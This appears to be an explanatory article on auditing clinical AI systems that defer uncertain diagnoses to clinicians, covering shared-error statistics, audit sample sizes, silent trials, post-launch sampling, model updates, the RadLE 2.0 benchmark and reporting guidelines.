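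The experts may also disagree with each other. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which of an AI's warnings were meaningful. They used the same guidelines and transcripts but showed only slight to fair agreement, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement served as the reference. If a hospital has no tissue results or follow-up to rely on, it should at least check whether it reaches the same conclusion with a different expert.

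### A thousand cases

Amoei and colleagues illustrate the audit with an invented hospital:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Clinicians err on 9.5% of cases and the AI on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about seven in 1,000. In the audit, both are wrong on 15 in 1,000, which is 2.1 times as many.

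The correlation coefficient makes the same overlap look small. It divides the covariance by a measure of how much each party's results vary:

correlation = (0.015 − 0.0071) / √(0.095 × 0.905 × 0.075 × 0.925) ≈ 0.10

Here 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The two statistics are consistent because errors are rare in this example. Even with twice the expected number of shared errors, the clinician is still right on 60 of the 75 cases the AI gets wrong.

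The ratio is hard to compare between tasks because its maximum depends on the error rates. In the invented hospital, it could reach 10.5. In Hou and colleagues' study of hoarse patients, where clinicians erred on half of their reads, it could not have exceeded 2. The ratio there was only about 1.2, yet the correlation was about 0.16, higher than in the invented hospital. Publishing all four counts is best because readers can calculate either statistic from them.

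### How many cases an audit needs

Amoei and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for the shared-error rate using Wilson's method, which handles rare events better than the usual "plus or minus" formula. The interval runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, or roughly 1.3 to 3.5 times the rate expected if the errors were independent. Because the whole interval is above that expected rate, a thousand cases are enough to show that these errors overlap more often than independent errors would.

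It is much harder to show that errors don't overlap more than chance predicts. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, a no-go threshold of 1.2 times the shared-error rate expected if errors were independent, which makes the threshold 0.855% here. A hospital passes only if the whole confidence interval for its shared-error rate lies below that threshold. In an audit of 1,000 cases, that requires two or fewer shared errors, when independence predicts seven. A clinician and an AI whose errors really are independent would therefore pass just 3% of such audits.

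With 20,000 cases, the limit is 145 shared errors and the expected number is 142 or 143, and the same pair would pass 60% of the time. By the same calculation, the pair would need about 40,000 cases to pass nearly 90% of the time. Few hospitals could establish the right answer for that many. Amoei and colleagues accept that an audit will sometimes be too small to decide, and say the hospital should then examine more cases or restrict the AI's use. They also want a tighter limit for errors that could cause serious harm, which are rarer still. If 1% of cases involve such an outcome, 1,000 cases will contain about ten.

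The threshold is a poor test for deferral. The Michigan AI would have failed it, with about twice as many shared errors as independence predicts, yet deferral there still scored slightly higher than the AI alone. A strict limit makes more sense for the use that Amoei and colleagues had in mind, a second reader who checks every case, because that check misses the errors both readers make.

### What a deferral system needs to know

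The four counts can't show whether deferral would help. Suppose the AI in the example defers 100 of the 1,000 cases, including 45 of its 75 errors. Two hospitals could have identical audit tables and still get opposite results:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors among deferred cases | 45 | 45 |
| Clinician errors among deferred cases | 27 | 52 |
| m_def | 55% | 55% |
| h_def | 73% | 48% |
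| Accuracy of the AI alone | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Combined accuracy | 94.3% | 91.8% |

In both hospitals, 12 of the 15 shared errors were among the deferred cases. The difference comes from the 80 cases that only the clinician got wrong. The AI deferred 15 of these in hospital A and 40 in hospital B. It was unsure about the cases it deferred, but its answers to these would have been right.

The audit should therefore record the AI's confidence on every case. The hospital can then calculate h_def and m_def at its intended threshold and at nearby ones without further reads. If the hospital uses these cases to choose the threshold, it needs other cases to test that threshold.

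Both figures need confidence intervals, which will be wide. Suppose the AI defers 200 of 1,000 cases, clinicians are right on 70% of them and the AI on 60%, and their errors on those cases are independent. The interval for the clinicians' 10-point advantage then runs from about 1 to 19 points. If the 200 cases come equally from four sites, the interval at each site runs from about −9 to +29 points, which is too wide to guide a decision. Hospitals that want separate results for each site or disease could audit every deferred case over a longer period but only a fraction of the cases the AI keeps, and weight the results to account for the difference in sampling.

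Measuring results for each disease is worth the trouble because an overall figure can hide a complete failure. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives an example in which an AI checks 100 medical notes for safety and agrees with clinicians on 90. Five of the ten disagreements are unsafe notes that the AI missed. With the same 90% agreement, the AI would have caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there were 50 of them, but none if there were only five.

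Experience can matter even more. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, compared radiologists and AI models on 50 difficult scans and X-rays. Expert radiologists were right on 83% and trainees on 45%, while Gemini 3.0 Pro scored between 51% and 57%, depending on how the researchers ran it. If a hospital measures h_def with its senior radiologists, the result won't apply to trainees who read the deferred cases at night.

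### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the AI processes live cases but clinicians don't see its output. This suits a paired audit because clinicians make all their ordinary reads without the AI's help. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British example in which an AI for chest X-rays first ran in this "shadow mode", with no influence on patients' care.

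Live running also exposes practical problems that don't show up in a curated set of past cases. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, it tests whether inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. Live running would also show how many cases the AI defers each day and whether they arrive faster than clinicians can read them.

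Hospitals have little guidance on how to run such a trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found huge variation in how hospitals conduct these trials and what they measure.

### Testing the deferral message

A silent trial can't measure how clinicians respond to the deferral message. The hospital could next randomly assign each deferred case to appear with either the message or an ordinary worklist entry. Clinicians would still read the cases the AI doesn't defer, so no patient would depend on the AI alone.

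To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 70% to 65%, the hospital would need about 1,400 deferred cases with the message and as many without it. If the AI defers 20% of cases, the hospital would have to process about 14,000 to get that many. A smaller hospital could rule out only large effects, unless it pooled its cases with other hospitals. If it randomised by week instead of by case, a hospital could also test worklists that contain only deferred cases, provided that other clinicians read the rest.

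If a hospital can't randomise, it may be able to use regression discontinuity, one of the alternatives Poursoltan and colleagues list, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. With the Michigan thresholds, for example, the AI decides a film that scores 0.356, while a physician reads one that scores 0.358. The two films should be about equally difficult, so a difference in accuracy between such groups shows the effect of deferral near the threshold. The comparison doesn't measure the effect on films far from the threshold, but it could help a hospital decide whether to move the threshold slightly.

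### The blind spot after launch

Once the system is live, clinicians stop reading the cases that the AI keeps. The hospital can no longer measure clinicians' accuracy on those cases or on all cases combined, and nobody routinely checks the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps. If clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases then falls from 70% to 65%, they may be tired or out of practice, or the AI may have started to defer harder cases. The hospital has no clinician reads of the kept cases to help it tell which.

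The remedy is to send clinicians a random sample of the cases the AI kept. Poursoltan and colleagues describe systems in which staff review "flagged or sampled" cases afterwards. Flagged cases are useful for finding errors, but only a random sample can show how often the AI errs on cases nobody had reason to suspect.

Suppose an AI keeps 80,000 of a hospital's 100,000 X-rays in a year, and radiologists read 2% of those, or 1,600. If the AI errs on 2% of the X-rays it keeps, the sample will contain about 32 errors, and the confidence interval for the error rate will run from 1.4% to 2.8%. If the error rate doubled, the hospital could see that clearly after a year. After a month, it would find about five errors instead of three, which could easily be chance.

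A sample of this size would therefore miss a sudden failure. The deferral rate changes sooner and takes no extra effort to monitor, though it won't change if a new scanner makes the AI wrong but confident. The radiologist Warren Gefter argues in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that AI working alone would need continuous, real-time detection of such changes, and that reliable methods for this don't currently exist.

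The readers shouldn't know which films belong to the sample. If every deferred film carries a message, they can tell that an unmarked film is one the AI decided. The hospital could leave the message off some deferred films, so that its absence reveals little. Those films would also provide new unaided reads for measuring h_def. Mixing in some of the films the AI decided might also help radiologists keep their sense of what a normal film looks like.

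All this takes staff time. The Royal College of Radiologists warned in January 2026 that introducing and monitoring AI can add to clinicians' workload. The 1,600 extra reads in the example are few compared with the 80,000 the AI saves, but the hospital also has to establish the right answers, including for cases where the radiologist and the AI agree.

### After a model update

An update can make an AI more accurate but a worse complement to clinicians. Suppose a new version of the AI in the thousand-case example makes only 30 errors that clinicians would have avoided, down from 60, but shares 20 errors with them, up from 15. Its accuracy rises from 92.5% to 95%, but clinicians are now right on only 60% of the cases it gets wrong, down from 80%. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift" and call for a new audit after every significant version change.

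*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* says laboratories should also consider retesting a system when its prompts, instructions or interfaces change. Deferral is another reason to retest, because the old threshold will select different cases if a new version spreads its confidence scores differently.

A repeat audit can take much less work than the first because the hospital already has clinicians' unaided reads and reference answers for the old cases. It only has to run the new version of the AI on them, provided that the maker did not train it on those cases.

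The old reads will go out of date, though, because clinicians may change as well. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* mentions a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The study was observational and concerned AI assistance rather than deferral, but it is a good reason to collect some new unaided reads each year.

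### RadLE 2.0

Public benchmarks could supply some of this evidence before a hospital buys an AI system. The second version of RadLE, which the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released in 2026, uses 200 cases to test whether 16 AI models defer a diagnosis to a human when they should. According to The Decoder, a model either rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

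This main score gives every "I don't know" zero points, whether or not a radiologist could have solved the case. Rejection learning likewise applies the same fixed penalty to every rejected case.

RadLE 2.0 also has a "handover readiness index", on which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first. The index combines how reliable a model's answers are when it works alone, what share of cases it answers alone, and how successfully it hands uncertain cases to specialists. The Decoder does not explain what counts as a successful handover. The lab has announced a full paper but not yet published it.

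What the index measures depends on how it defines a successful handover. If a handover succeeds whenever the model would have been wrong, the index measures only the AI's side. If the index gives full credit for every case that reaches a specialist, it sets h_def to 1, which would be far too generous on these cases because the radiologists earned only about half of the available points. It would be better to report how often the radiologists were right on the cases each model handed over, which the lab could do because it has both the panel's results and the models'.

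Even then, the result would not apply directly to a hospital. Datta and colleagues, who created RadLE, say they deliberately weighted the first version towards complex cases that radiologists struggle with. A hospital's ordinary deferred cases may be easier, and the mix of diseases will differ.

Discussions of deferral in other benchmarks leave out the clinician. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tests open language models on Spain's entrance exam for specialist training, requires a model's confidence to be calibrated and to separate right answers from wrong ones before it is used to defer. Both conditions are necessary for a good threshold, but a model can meet them and still pass its hardest cases to a clinician who does worse on them.

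### Reporting guidance

Medical journals often ask researchers to follow a reporting checklist. The main one for the accuracy of diagnostic AI is STARD-AI, published by Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It emphasises where the data came from, how people labelled them, and whether the researchers tested the AI on outside data and checked it for fairness, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* also includes the AI's intended use and its place in the clinical workflow, but a study of an AI's accuracy can report all of this without including any clinician's reading of the cases.

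Guidelines for later stages of testing come closer to addressing this question. CONSORT-AI, which Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published in 2020, covers randomised trials. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* explains that its additional items include the version of the algorithm, the interaction between people and the AI, and an analysis of errors. DECIDE-AI covers early tests in real clinics and also includes items on the users and how they interact with the AI.

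An analysis of the AI's errors could easily report whether clinicians made the same ones, but Amoei and colleagues know of no current reporting standard that requires it. A study of deferral could report this in a small table with the four counts from the paired audit, the deferral rate, and h_def and m_def with their confidence intervals. Researchers who have only the AI's results could leave the clinician's cells blank, which would at least stop readers from assuming they were measured.
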